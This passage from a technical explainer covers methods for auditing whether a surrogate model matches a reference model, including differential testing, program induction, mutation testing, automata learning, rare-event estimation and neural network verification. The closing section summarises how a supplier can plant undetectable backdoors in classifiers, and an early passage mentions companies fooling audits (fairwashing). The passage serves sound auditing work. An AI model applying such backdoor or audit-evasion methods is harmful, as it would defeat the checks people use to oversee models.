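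To catch a company that does this, the auditor needs data the company doesn't control. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes a method that compares the answers from the company's audit interface with a second, trusted source, which doesn't have to match the interface perfectly. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), designing audits that are reliable against more advanced manipulation is still an open problem.

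## Searching for inputs on which the two disagree

An auditor who can run both the surrogate and the reference model can choose inputs on which they are likely to disagree and compare their answers, instead of waiting for a disagreement to turn up in a random sample. Software engineers call this differential testing.

Suppose the ticket program reads only the first 1,000 characters of a ticket, and one ticket in 10,000 has its request after that point. A random sample of 400 tickets has a 4% chance of containing such a ticket, and the engineer would need about 30,000 random tickets for a 95% chance. But if she notices the cut-off in the code, she can write three long tickets with the request at the end and find the fault in three model calls.

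A single disagreement proves that the two systems are not equivalent. But the share of disagreements among inputs chosen by a search doesn't estimate d, because D may rarely or never produce such inputs. A search that finds no disagreements doesn't give an upper bound on d either, because the rule of three applies only to inputs drawn at random from D. An engineer needs a random sample to estimate d and a search to find faults, and she should keep the tickets from the search out of the sample.

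### Questions that separate candidate programs

When several programs reproduce every example, an engineer can look for a distinguishing input, one on which at least two of them give different outputs. She runs the reference model on that input, discards every program whose output differs from the model's, and repeats until one program is left or she can't find an input that separates the rest.

Suppose the ticket engineer has three candidate rule lists, all consistent with her construction examples. Each list applies its first matching rule.

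- A: "cancel" means cancellation, "refund" means billing, "account" means account access.
- B: "refund" means billing, "cancel" means cancellation, "account" means account access.
- C: "cancel" or "close" means cancellation, "refund" means billing, "account" means account access.

| Ticket | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Please cancel my plan." | cancellation | cancellation | cancellation |
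| 2. "Cancel my plan and refund this month." | cancellation | billing | cancellation |
| 3. "Please close my account." | account access | account access | cancellation |

Ticket 1 can't distinguish the three lists because they all give it the same label. The engineer asks the model about ticket 2, and the answer "cancellation" eliminates B. She then asks about ticket 3, and the same answer eliminates A and leaves C. If the model had answered "technical fault" to either question, all three lists would have been wrong and she would have had to write new ones.

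C is the best of the three, but it would still file "Your technician cancelled my appointment" under cancellation. A and B would make the same mistake, so comparing the three with each other could never expose it.

The choice of question matters more when there are more candidates. Ten questions reduce 1,024 candidates to one if each question halves the set, but a question on which one candidate differs from all the rest will usually eliminate only that one. In the word-splitting task, five questions might have been enough to separate the 18 programs left after twelve examples, if there were inputs that split them evenly.

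### Candidates written by a language model

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, apply this procedure to ordinary Python, where nobody can list all the candidates. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model writes 64 programs from the examples available so far. A language model also supplies 64 test inputs.
2. The method runs every program on every test input and groups the programs whose outputs all match.
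3. Each group gets a weight based on how probable the language model considers its programs. Programs that contradict an example get no weight.
4. The method picks the test input whose answer should be most informative, asks for the true output and discards the programs that got it wrong.
5. If too few programs are left, the language model writes new ones with the new example in its prompt.
6. The method stops when one group holds more than half of the weight.

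The expected information from a question, in bits, is

−Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y), summed over the possible answers y,

where p(y) is the total weight of the groups that predict y. Suppose the rule lists A, B and C have weights of 45%, 30% and 25%. Ticket 2 is then worth 0.88 bits, ticket 3 is worth 0.81 and ticket 1 is worth nothing. The method asks about ticket 2, and the answer eliminates B. A's share of the remaining weight is now 64%, so the method stops and returns A. One more question would have shown that C was the right choice.

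Chan and Cotterell prove that this is the only way the exact method can go wrong when the right group is among the candidates: it returns a wrong group if and only if some group with more initial weight than the right one fits all the answers so far. They also bound the number of questions. If the right group starts with weight p, no more than half, and every answer brings at least γ bits, the method stops after at most

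(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p)) + 1

questions, rounded down. For p = 1/64 and γ = 1, that is six. The bound doesn't contain the error rate ε that the engineer will tolerate, whereas the number of random checks grows in proportion to 1/ε. The saving is possible because running candidates on test inputs costs no calls to the reference model. But the resulting guarantee covers only the distribution from which the test inputs came, and it holds only if the method has settled on the right group.

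They tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions. A system is given one or ten examples of what a function does and may request more, up to a total of 30. They compared the method with an agent that uses the same language model but decides what to ask and when to stop. The table shows the results with one starting example.

| Model | Accuracy, agent | Accuracy, new method | Examples, agent | Examples, new method |
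|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

Chan and Cotterell report the largest gain in accuracy, 22 percentage points, for Olmo when it started with ten examples. They report the largest saving, 10.5 examples, for Qwen2.5-7B when it started with one. Ministral became less accurate in both settings.

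The questions explain only part of the gain. For Olmo, returning a program from the heaviest group before asking any questions gave 15.9% accuracy, and the questions raised this to about 24%. Picking questions at random gave about the same accuracy as picking the most informative ones, but needed about one more example per run.

Most runs still failed. Depending on the model, 34% to 63% of runs returned a wrong program, and in another 13% to 49% the language model wrote no program that fitted all the answers. The runs that returned a program had seen, on average, fewer than three of a possible 30 examples. They stopped early because the language models gave the program they ranked highest far more weight than it deserved. An engineer who can make more calls could require a program to hold 95% of the weight, instead of half, before stopping, although an overconfident model might also reach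 that threshold too soon.

Even these accuracies depend on a search, because Chan and Cotterell count a program as correct if a testing tool that uses a language model to look for differences finds none. They also note that the method needs token probabilities, which closed providers may not return, and that it makes 32 to 78 calls to the model that writes the programs, compared with 5 to 10 for the agent. The extra calls can be worthwhile for a surrogate if a small, cheap model writes the candidates and the reference model only answers the questions.

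### Inputs that are waiting for an answer

Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, consider someone with a long spreadsheet column and only one cell filled in. The other inputs have no outputs yet, but they show which cases the program will have to handle. Their system, SYNTRA, has a language model write 32 programs from the one example, runs those that fit it on the remaining inputs, and looks for inputs on which they differ. For each such input, it counts how many candidates the least helpful answer would eliminate, then queries the input with the highest count. If eight candidates split four against four on one input and seven against one on another, the least helpful answer eliminates four candidates on the first input and one on the second, so SYNTRA queries the first.

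A second, usually stronger language model provides the answers by predicting the right output from the candidates' suggestions. On 119 string-editing tasks for which the first model had written both right and wrong programs, choosing a random program that fitted the example solved 66.6% of tasks, while SYNTRA solved 93.3% with 131 calls to the second model. Asking that model for every output directly solved 85.7% and took 476 calls. As on CodeARC, the choice of question mostly affected efficiency, since random questions also solved 93.3%, with 144 calls. On the full set of tasks, including those with no correct candidate, SYNTRA raised the success rate from 72.7% to 82.5%.

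A wrong prediction by the second model can eliminate the right program. In one task, the example turned "worCiqshr…" into "wor". The intended rule was to keep everything before the first capital letter, but another candidate kept the first three characters. For the input "htvpAsgrw…", the second model predicted "htv", so SYNTRA discarded the program that correctly returned "htvp". Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps less when the inputs are meaningless strings like these. It also needs visible inputs, can't help if none of the candidate programs is correct, and may pass on the second model's biases. They ran each experiment only once.

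The ticket engineer can use the same idea without relying on predictions. Running all her candidates on every archived ticket takes almost no compute, so she can find the tickets on which they differ and run the reference model on those. She should run it several times per ticket and take the majority answer, because a single unusual answer would permanently eliminate a good candidate.

### Tests built from the program's branches

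Once a single program is left, there are no rivals to compare it with, but its code still suggests where to look. The engineer lists the conditions the program checks and writes inputs for each one. Besides a plain case, she needs a ticket that means the same thing in other words and one that meets the condition by accident. For list C, she might write these:

| Condition | Plain case | Same meaning, other words | Meets the condition by accident |
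|---|---|---|---|
| "cancel" or "close" | "Please cancel my plan." | "I want to end my subscription." | "The app closes when I log in." |
| "refund" | "Please refund my last payment." | "I want my money back." | "The refund page won't load." |
| "account" | "I can't get into my account." | "My password no longer works." | "Do business accounts get a discount?" |

She then runs the program and the reference model on all of them. If a condition contains a number, she tests values on both sides of it. For a rule that requires the word "invoice" at least three times, she would write tickets that contain it two, three and four times. For many kinds of code, symbolic execution tools generate test inputs automatically by collecting the conditions along each path and solving for an input that meets them.

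Testing each rule separately can miss mistakes in the order of the rules. Lists A and B differ only in the order of two rules, so they can disagree only on tickets that contain both "cancel" and "refund". Ten yes/no conditions can combine in up to 1,024 ways, which is too many to test by hand, but they form only 45 pairs. Testing one ticket for each pair would catch most ordering mistakes.

The last branch is the hardest to test because it handles every ticket that matched no rule. The programmer didn't anticipate these tickets, so an engineer can't tell from the code what they contain. The best source of tests is the archive of real tickets. The engineer can collect those that reached this branch, group them by language, length or topic, and send some from each group to the reference model.

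A distilled network has no list of conditions to read, but its probabilities can help find tickets on which it and the larger system may disagree. When the network's top two labels for a ticket are nearly tied, the ticket lies close to a boundary between labels, and a small error in the boundary's position would change its label. This method won't find tickets on which the network is confident and wrong.

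### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how sensitive a set of tests is to changes in a program. The tester makes a small deliberate change, called a mutation, and checks whether any test gives a different result. Suppose the ticket program contains 60 keywords. The engineer deletes one at a time and reruns the program on her 400 validation tickets. If 22 of the deletions don't change any labels, her sample contains no evidence about whether those 22 keywords are right. She can find this out without any model calls, and then write new tickets that test those keywords.

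In *FAULTLENS*, Liu, Lyu and Zhang (2026) used mutations to find a short list of tests that would work for programs not yet written. They studied 20 generated programs that choose which database indexes to activate over 60 rounds. For each of four settings, they built a full set of 1,620 or 2,700 tests, called probes. In every round, some probes try eight values around each threshold, ranging from zero to twice the threshold and including 0.999 and 1.001 times it. Others repeat an observation, swap the order of two observations or include an unknown one.

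They then made 1,960 faulty versions of the programs, of which 1,779 behaved differently somewhere in the full set or broke a basic rule, such as the ban on importing other software. FaultLens uses the results to rank the probes in two ways. The greedy ranking repeatedly adds the probe that catches the most faults not yet caught. The other ignores the faults and covers as many kinds of probe and periods of time as it can. FaultLens takes probes alternately from the two rankings. The researchers built the rankings from the first three generations of programs and tested them on 582 faults in the last two.

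| Probes used | Greedy ranking | Alternating | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.4% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 96.4% | 91.9% | 76.9% |
| 16 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 89.2% |
| 32 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 95.6% |

In the random column, thirty-two probes drawn from the full set caught 95.6% of the faults because the researchers had already built that set around thresholds, order and repetition. Random inputs from ordinary use would probably do much worse, so an engineer with limited time should work on the list of cases before ranking it.

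Alternating helps most when the faults are of a new kind. When Liu and colleagues left a family of faults out while building the rankings, 32 greedy probes caught an average of 84.6% of that family and 32 alternating probes caught 94.9%. Alternating probes did worst on programs whose actions had shifted to the wrong round, catching 68.8% of them.

A probe catches a fault if the altered program behaves differently from the original, so these figures don't measure agreement with a reference model, and an error in the original counts as correct behaviour. The full set catches all 582 faults because a fault was counted only if some probe in the set caught it. To audit a surrogate, an engineer would use mutations to choose the inputs and then run the reference model on them to get the right answers. A short list matters more in that case, because 2,700 calls to a large model cost real money, while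 the full set ran in about 59 milliseconds per program.

Tests can also be bad in ways that have nothing to do with coverage. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramGym*, built 1,648 environments in which AI agents learn to rebuild a program from its documentation and by running it, without seeing its source code. Language models write the tests that compare each copy with the original, and four checks screen them:

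- The pass check finds tests that the original program itself fails.
- The double check repeats each test and finds those whose result varies.
- The dummy check finds tests that a dummy program passes.
- The weak-assertion check finds tests that look at too little of the output.

The final collection has 665,512 tests, which on average run 73% of the original program's code. Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely passed every test. With their best setup, one model passed an average of 55.7% of the tests for 200 programs in a separate benchmark, but fully reproduced only one program.

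The ticket engineer can adopt the first two checks unchanged, removing test tickets on which the reference model doesn't usually give the expected label or keeps changing its answer. She should be more careful with the dummy check. If the model labels "Do business accounts get a discount?" as "none of these", a program that always gives that answer would pass the test, but the ticket still catches a keyword rule that fires by accident. Such tickets are worth keeping, like the unchanged strings in Du's tasks, but she should report them separately.

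### Learning a system's states

Some surrogates, such as the small models that carry out customer-service procedures, respond to a whole series of inputs. The auditor then has to search over sequences of inputs, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. Automata learning organises this search.

An automaton is a machine that has a finite number of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. One example is a login system that locks an account after three wrong passwords in a row. It has four states: no wrong passwords since the last correct one, one wrong password, two, and locked. A tester who can't see inside it sends wrong passwords (W) and correct ones (C) and observes which logins succeed.

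In 1987 Dana Angluin published an algorithm that learns a finite automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the system's response to a given sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a complete proposed automaton matches the system and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, which is a sequence where the two differ.

In the login system, C succeeds both at the start and after one W, so the learner initially treats these situations as the same state. It proposes a one-state automaton in which the correct password always works. It receives the counterexample WWWC, on which the system refuses the correct password. The learner then looks for endings that distinguish the situations along this sequence. The ending WWC succeeds from the start but fails after one W, so these must be different states. Similarly, WC separates one W from two, and C separates two from three.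 The learner then proposes a four-state automaton, which is correct. Angluin proved that the learner never needs more proposals than the system has states.

No one can answer an equivalence query about a black box. Testers instead run many test sequences and accept the proposed automaton if it predicts all the results. If the account locked only after 50 wrong passwords in a row, the one-state automaton would pass every test of 50 or fewer inputs.

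Testing can prove that two automata are equivalent if the number of states has a known limit. If one automaton has m states, another has at most n, and they differ at all, then they differ on some sequence of fewer than m + n inputs. To compare the one-state proposal with a system of at most four states, the tester only has to try the 16 sequences of four passwords. If the two agree on all of them, they are equivalent. With a limit of 51 states, she would have to try over two quadrillion sequences of 51 passwords. Better test plans need far fewer sequences, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of states that the proposal might be missing.

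Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav found a more effective substitute for the equivalence query in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018). A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and summarizes what it has read in a list of numbers. They divided the possible summaries into a few regions and treated each region as a state, which gave them a rough automaton to compare with the learner's proposal. When the two automata classified a sequence differently, they ran the network on it. If the proposal was wrong, they gave the sequence to the learner as a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they divided the regions more finely.

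This search exposed faults in networks that had tested perfectly. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on its training or test strings but accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random strings are a poor way to explore such a task. A random seven-character string made from 26 letters, ten digits, "@" and "." has the form of a valid address, such as a@b.com or a@b.net, only about once in 61 million draws. The search can still miss disagreements, because it ends when the proposal and the rough automaton agree, even though the network may differ from both.

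An auditor who wants to check one rule may not need the complete automaton. Suppose the surrogate must never issue a refund before checking the customer's identity. In black-box checking, software searches every automaton the learner proposes, including early and incomplete ones, for a sequence that breaks the rule. It then tries that sequence on the surrogate itself. If the surrogate breaks the rule, the auditor has found a fault. Otherwise, the learner has a new counterexample.

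Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested this on 77 models of network protocols and industrial controllers. Where they could learn the full automaton, black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the whole automaton before checking it. On an industrial benchmark with a limited number of queries, it still found 94% of the violations. One of those systems had 3,966 states, but proposals with about 29 states were enough to show that it broke five of its 17 rules. On a simpler group of systems, ordinary tests derived from the rules found only about 70% of the violations that black-box checking found, even though they used ten times as many tests as black-box checking used queries.

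Pellen and colleagues could measure the 94% only because they simulated systems whose complete behaviour they already knew. They state that nobody can be sure a learned model of a real black box is correct without strong and usually unrealistic assumptions, such as a limit on the number of states. Test plans that guarantee a result must try every continuation up to a chosen length from each known state. Some of the simulated systems accept 200 inputs, and for those the researchers could not go beyond two steps. A third step would have required eight million continuations per state.

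Their systems also respond the same way every time. To use the method on a surrogate that talks to customers, an engineer would have to define a short list of events, such as "customer gives an order number", turn each into an actual message, and sort the replies into a few types. She would find only faults visible at that level of detail. When she finds one, she should run the same conversation on the reference model, because the surrogate may have copied the fault from it.

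### Disagreement rates too small to sample

Importance sampling can estimate a disagreement rate that is too small for a random sample to measure. The auditor draws inputs from another distribution, Q, which produces disagreements more often than D does, and then corrects for having done so:

d = E[(D(x)/Q(x)) · 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)]], with x drawn from Q.

Suppose one ticket in a million contains a pasted log file, and the program and the model disagree only on those tickets. The auditor builds a sample in which half the tickets contain log files, so each of these gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. If she finds 300 disagreements in 1,000 tickets, her estimate of d is 0.3 × 0.000002, or 0.6 per million. A random sample would need more than a million tickets to contain one such disagreement on average. But the estimate leaves out any disagreement on inputs that Q never produces,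 so its completeness depends on how thorough the search was.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested this approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often small language models would output a particular next token, using tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran the models about four billion times to establish the true rates, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the rare token more likely.

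They compared this with activation extrapolation, which doesn't have to find any input that produces the token. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the internal values the model uses to compute each token's score, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often the rare token would score highest under that distribution. One version splits each list of values into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, which turns 65,000 runs into about four billion combinations. If the parts aren't independent, the estimate will be inaccurate.

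Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. The models had at most four layers, and the inputs came from simple distributions in which each token is independent of the others.

Applying these methods to a surrogate would extend this work, since the event to estimate would be a disagreement between two systems instead of one model's choice of token. If the reference model is behind a provider's interface, the engineer can't record its internal values or use them to guide a search, and a keyword program has no scores to extrapolate. Importance sampling also requires the ratio D(x)/Q(x). Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they defined D by a formula, but the ticket engineer only has an archive. She can estimate the ratio for groups of tickets that she can recognise and count, such as those with log files, and the method then amounts to stratified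 sampling.

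## Proving agreement over a whole region of inputs

A search can find a disagreement, but it can't show that none exists. For small neural networks, software can sometimes prove agreement on every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given photo by at most a few brightness levels per pixel.

### Three properties that software can prove

Let R be the region, and let f_i(x) and g_i(x) be the scores (logits) that the reference model and the surrogate give to label i. Researchers have tried to prove that:

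- the scores stay within a tolerance ε of each other, so that |f_i(x) − g_i(x)| ≤ ε for every label i and every x in R;
- f and g have the same top answer for every x in R;
- f and g have the same top answer for every x in R on which f gives its top label a probability of at least c.

Close scores don't guarantee the same answer. Suppose two networks, f and g, sort tickets into billing and cancellation. On one ticket, f scores billing 2.02 and cancellation 1.98, while g scores them 1.98 and 2.02. Each score differs by 0.04, which is within a tolerance of 0.05, but the networks send the ticket to different queues. A surrogate can also give the same answer as f on every ticket while its scores are far outside the tolerance, for example if it doubles every score.

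The ticket changed queues because f was almost undecided. If every score can move by up to ε, the top label's lead over any other label can shrink by up to 2ε, a bound that also appears in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026). When f gives its top label a probability of at least c, that label leads every other by at least ln(c/(1 − c)). So two networks within tolerance ε must agree wherever

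ln(c/(1 − c)) > 2ε.

For ε = 0.05, they agree on every input where f gives its top answer a probability above 52.5%. For ε = 1, that probability has to be above 88%.

All three properties are hard to check. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that checking for the same top answer is coNP-complete, as earlier researchers had shown for the tolerance property. Every known method can therefore take exponentially longer as the networks grow, although many cases are much easier.

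### How differential verification works

The obvious approach is to compute the range of scores each network can produce on R and compare the two ranges. Differential verification also tracks the difference between the networks at every layer. It requires networks with the same number of layers, where each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function).

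1. The software encloses R in a simple shape. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference between them starts at exactly zero.
2. At a weighted sum, let W_f and W_g be the two networks' weights, b_f and b_g the constants they add, y_g the values entering g's layer, and Δ the difference so far. The new difference is W_f·Δ + (W_f − W_g)·y_g + (b_f − b_g). It is small if the networks agreed up to this layer and have similar weights.
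3. At a ReLU, the software checks whether each neuron's input is always positive, always negative or sometimes either. If both neurons' inputs are always positive, the difference passes through unchanged. If both are always negative, it becomes zero. When the sign can vary, the software often has to use an enclosure slightly larger than the true set of values.
4. At the output, the software checks whether the enclosures imply the property.
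5. If they don't, it looks for an input that seems to break the property and runs both networks on it. A real violation is a counterexample, and the search ends. Otherwise the software splits the region in half and repeats the process on each half.

The software has a proof when every piece passes. It may also run out of time and establish nothing.

An example with one neuron shows why tracking the difference helps. The input x lies between 0 and 10. The neuron in f computes ReLU(x − 4), and the matching neuron in g computes ReLU(0.9x − 4).

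| Stage | f alone | g alone | Difference from separate ranges | Tracked difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | −4 to 6 | −4 to 5 | −9 to 10 | 0 to 1 |
| After ReLU | 0 to 6 | 0 to 5 | −5 to 6 | 0 to 1 |

The separate ranges allow f to be at its highest while g is at its lowest, which can't happen because both neurons receive the same x. The tracked difference before the ReLU is (x − 4) − (0.9x − 4) = 0.1x, which is at most 1. A ReLU can't enlarge a difference or reverse its sign.

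Suppose that f's output multiplies its neuron by 3 and g's output multiplies its neuron by 3.1. By the formula in step 2, the new difference is 3·Δ − 0.1·y_g, which lies between −0.5 and 3. Because 3 exceeds 2.75, the software has to split the region to prove a tolerance of 2.75. The difference is at most 1.5 on x from 0 to 5, at most 2.2 from 5 to 7.5, and at most 2.725 from 7.5 to 10, so three pieces are enough. With separate ranges, the pieces near x = 10 would have to be less than 0.09 wide. A tolerance of 2.4 would fail however finely the software split the region, because the outputs at x = 10 are 18 and 15.5, which differ by 2.5.

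Teuber and colleagues use zonotopes instead of plain intervals. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of a few shared variables, each between −1 and 1, so it records how values depend on the same input. This removes much of the overestimation in the example, but using a separate zonotope for each network still loses precision at every ReLU whose input can have either sign. Even for two identical copies of a network, the separate zonotopes may allow a nonzero difference, while tracking the difference directly gives exactly zero.

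### What the method proved

Teuber and colleagues built a tool called VeryDiff and used it to compare networks with pruned versions, which had some neurons or weights removed and were sometimes trained further. They ran the tool with and without tracking the difference between the two networks.

| Property | Networks | Checks | Proved with tracking | Proved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within tolerance | Aircraft collision avoidance | 306 | 150 | 149 |
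| Scores within tolerance | Handwritten digits, pruned | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| Scores within tolerance | Handwritten digits, pruned and retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |
| Same top answer | Handwritten digits, pruned | 1,199 | 885 | 895 |
| Same top answer | Handwritten digits, pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Same top answer where f is confident | Particle physics | 1,600 | 77 | 73 |
| Same top answer where f is confident | Rice varieties, pruned | 640 | 236 | 200 |
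| Same top answer where f is confident | Rice varieties, pruned and retrained | 1,152 | 347 | 339 |

Tracking helped most with tolerances on images, which have 784 inputs. It made no real difference to the number of proofs for the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs.

Tracking gave no usable information for the plain "same top answer" property and took some extra time. Suppose it shows that billing's lead can be up to 0.5 smaller in g than in f. If all we know is that f chose billing, billing's lead in f could be barely above zero, so its lead in g could be almost −0.5 and g might choose another label. If f is at least 90% sure, billing's lead in f is at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so its lead in g is at least 1.7 and g must also choose billing. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limit on proving the plain property applies to differential verification in general, not just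 their tool.

VeryDiff was also typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, on collision-avoidance problems that both could solve. On the particle networks, it proved 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, and was typically over 300 times as fast on the cases both solved. But α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digits, 110 compared with 62, probably because it starts with a heuristic search for them.

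The largest networks had three layers of 1,024 neurons, and the proofs for them covered only small regions around single images. The regions for the particle networks were much larger, up to three standard deviations in each of 16 inputs, but those networks had at most 160 hidden neurons. VeryDiff found real counterexamples in 1,427 of the 1,600 particle checks, which is unsurprising because some of the pruned networks had fallen from about 75% accuracy to below 40%. Some of the successful proofs are also not very informative, because they apply only where f's confidence is at least 99.99999%.

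The speed advantage shrinks with larger differences between the two networks' weights and with more layers. The method therefore suits a pruned or quantized copy much better than a student trained from scratch, whose neurons don't correspond to the teacher's. Teuber and colleagues also note that none of the available equivalence tools has a principled argument that its proofs hold despite rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

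### Later tools

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement that every input pass. It proves that the scores stay within tolerance on at least a given share of a region, so one rare exception doesn't disqualify an otherwise good compressed model. This share is similar to fidelity, but it is a share of an assumed distribution, such as a uniform one around a chosen input, rather than of the inputs a company actually receives.

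The paper's bounds can be loose. In its one-input example, a better inequality raises the guaranteed share from 13.9% to 23.6%, but a direct calculation from the same limits on the difference gives 78%. The paper uses inequalities because direct calculation gets difficult with many inputs.

Another approach is to reuse parts of a proof about the original network. *MUC-G4* (2025) tries them on the compressed network. More of the proof still held after quantization than after pruning, apparently because pruning changes which neurons are active. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a general tool that can verify a network whose weights vary within limits. The tool switches to probabilistic guarantees when exact verification would take too long.

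Several recent tools apply similar ideas to a single network that receives two slightly different inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) extends VeryDiff to this case and handles layers 500 neurons wide, networks six layers deep with 50 neurons in each, and up to 561 inputs. The previous best method for the same property handled 15 neurons. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits problems by the sign of the difference between paired neurons instead of the sign of one neuron's input. The resulting tool solved more of 817 problems than the methods it was compared with. It might also help compare two networks, but the paper does not test that.

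### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

If the possible inputs are few enough, the simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs that use knowledge of how a model works. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

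The models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Knowing part of this structure already saves a lot of work. Because of how attention combines its inputs, if a model is right on certain simpler sequences built from the numbers in a given sequence, it must also be right on that sequence. The simpler sequences each contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer to check. Even shorter proofs use the whole explanation and replace parts of the model with approximations.

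| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the whole mechanism | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the leftover terms | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If several small errors could add up, the proof must allow for that, even if they mostly cancel in the real model. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless. They consider this the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

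These results are also proofs about a surrogate, a one-line program that returns the largest of four numbers. The program agrees with the transformer exactly when the transformer is right, so the second row of the table guarantees an average fidelity of at least 95.3% over all inputs. A random sample would give a tighter bound. If the engineer tried 3,000 random inputs and found two disagreements, she could be 95% confident of a fidelity of at least 99.8%. But the proof's bound is certain, and the proof also tests whether the researchers' account of the mechanism is good enough to predict the model's behaviour.

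Later researchers have mainly taken up this last use. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025, treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues' transformers had a single layer and no multilayer perceptrons, which made them far simpler than a language model.

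### Why the proofs don't reach a large language model

The ticket engineer can't use any of these methods to prove that her program matches the language model. The most obvious obstacle is size, because the largest networks in Teuber and colleagues' experiments had about 3,000 hidden neurons, while large language models have billions of weights. Every method in this section except running all the inputs also requires the model's weights, and she doesn't have them if the model is available only through a provider's interface. Her keyword program also has no layers to pair with the model's.

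*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks equivalence for large models, but it compares implementations of the same model in different software frameworks. Both versions are meant to carry out the same calculation, so a tool can match them step by step. A surrogate, by contrast, is useful because it does a different calculation that takes less computation.

Text is also hard to enclose in a region. A small change in every pixel leaves an image looking the same, so a box around the image is a sensible set of inputs. But adding "don't" to "cancel my plan" reverses the request, while "I want to end my subscription" means nearly the same as the original and shares almost no words with it. The engineer could draw a box around the numbers that represent each word inside a model, but most points in that box correspond to no text. Checking every text is impossible, since a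 vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 messages of 100 tokens.

Even with unlimited computing power, she would have to say which inputs matter, and nobody has a formal description of all the tickets a customer might write. If she includes every possible string, the two systems will disagree on some meaningless ones and the proof will fail. If she includes only strings like those in the archive, the proof won't cover the new kinds of ticket she is worried about.

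Narrower claims can still be proved. If a surrogate takes only three menu choices, with 5, 20 and 4 options, there are 400 possible inputs, and an auditor can run both systems on all of them. She can also prove facts about a surrogate program alone, such as that every ticket containing the word "stolen" goes to a person. This doesn't show that the original model would do the same, but it may be what the company needs.

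### Deviations that no black-box test can find

Without proofs, an auditor has to rely on tests, and a dishonest supplier can defeat tests that only look at answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could build in a backdoor, a hidden way to control the model's decisions. It could then sell applicants a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

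"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that someone with a secret key can slightly alter any input to get the output they want. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can only query the original and altered models, however it chooses its queries, will find even one input on which they differ. An auditor who compares a surrogate with its reference by querying both is in the same position, so random samples, differential testing and searches guided by the models' outputs would all find no difference.

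The result depends on several premises:

- Secure digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody can forge a signature in a feasible amount of time without the secret key. This is a standard assumption in cryptography, and much of internet security depends on it, but nobody has proved it.
- The tester has limited computing power. With unlimited time, she could try every input and find the differences.
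- The tester sees only the models' answers. For two particular ways of training simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data, under other cryptographic assumptions. They don't show this for networks in general.
- The supplier plants the deviation deliberately and keeps the key.

Because of the last premise, the theorem doesn't apply to accidental faults. The ticket program's 1,000-character cut-off, for example, has no key protecting it. Accidental faults usually have causes that suggest where to look, though some may still be very hard to find. The theorem rules out only a general black-box test that would expose every deviation, including those designed to escape it.

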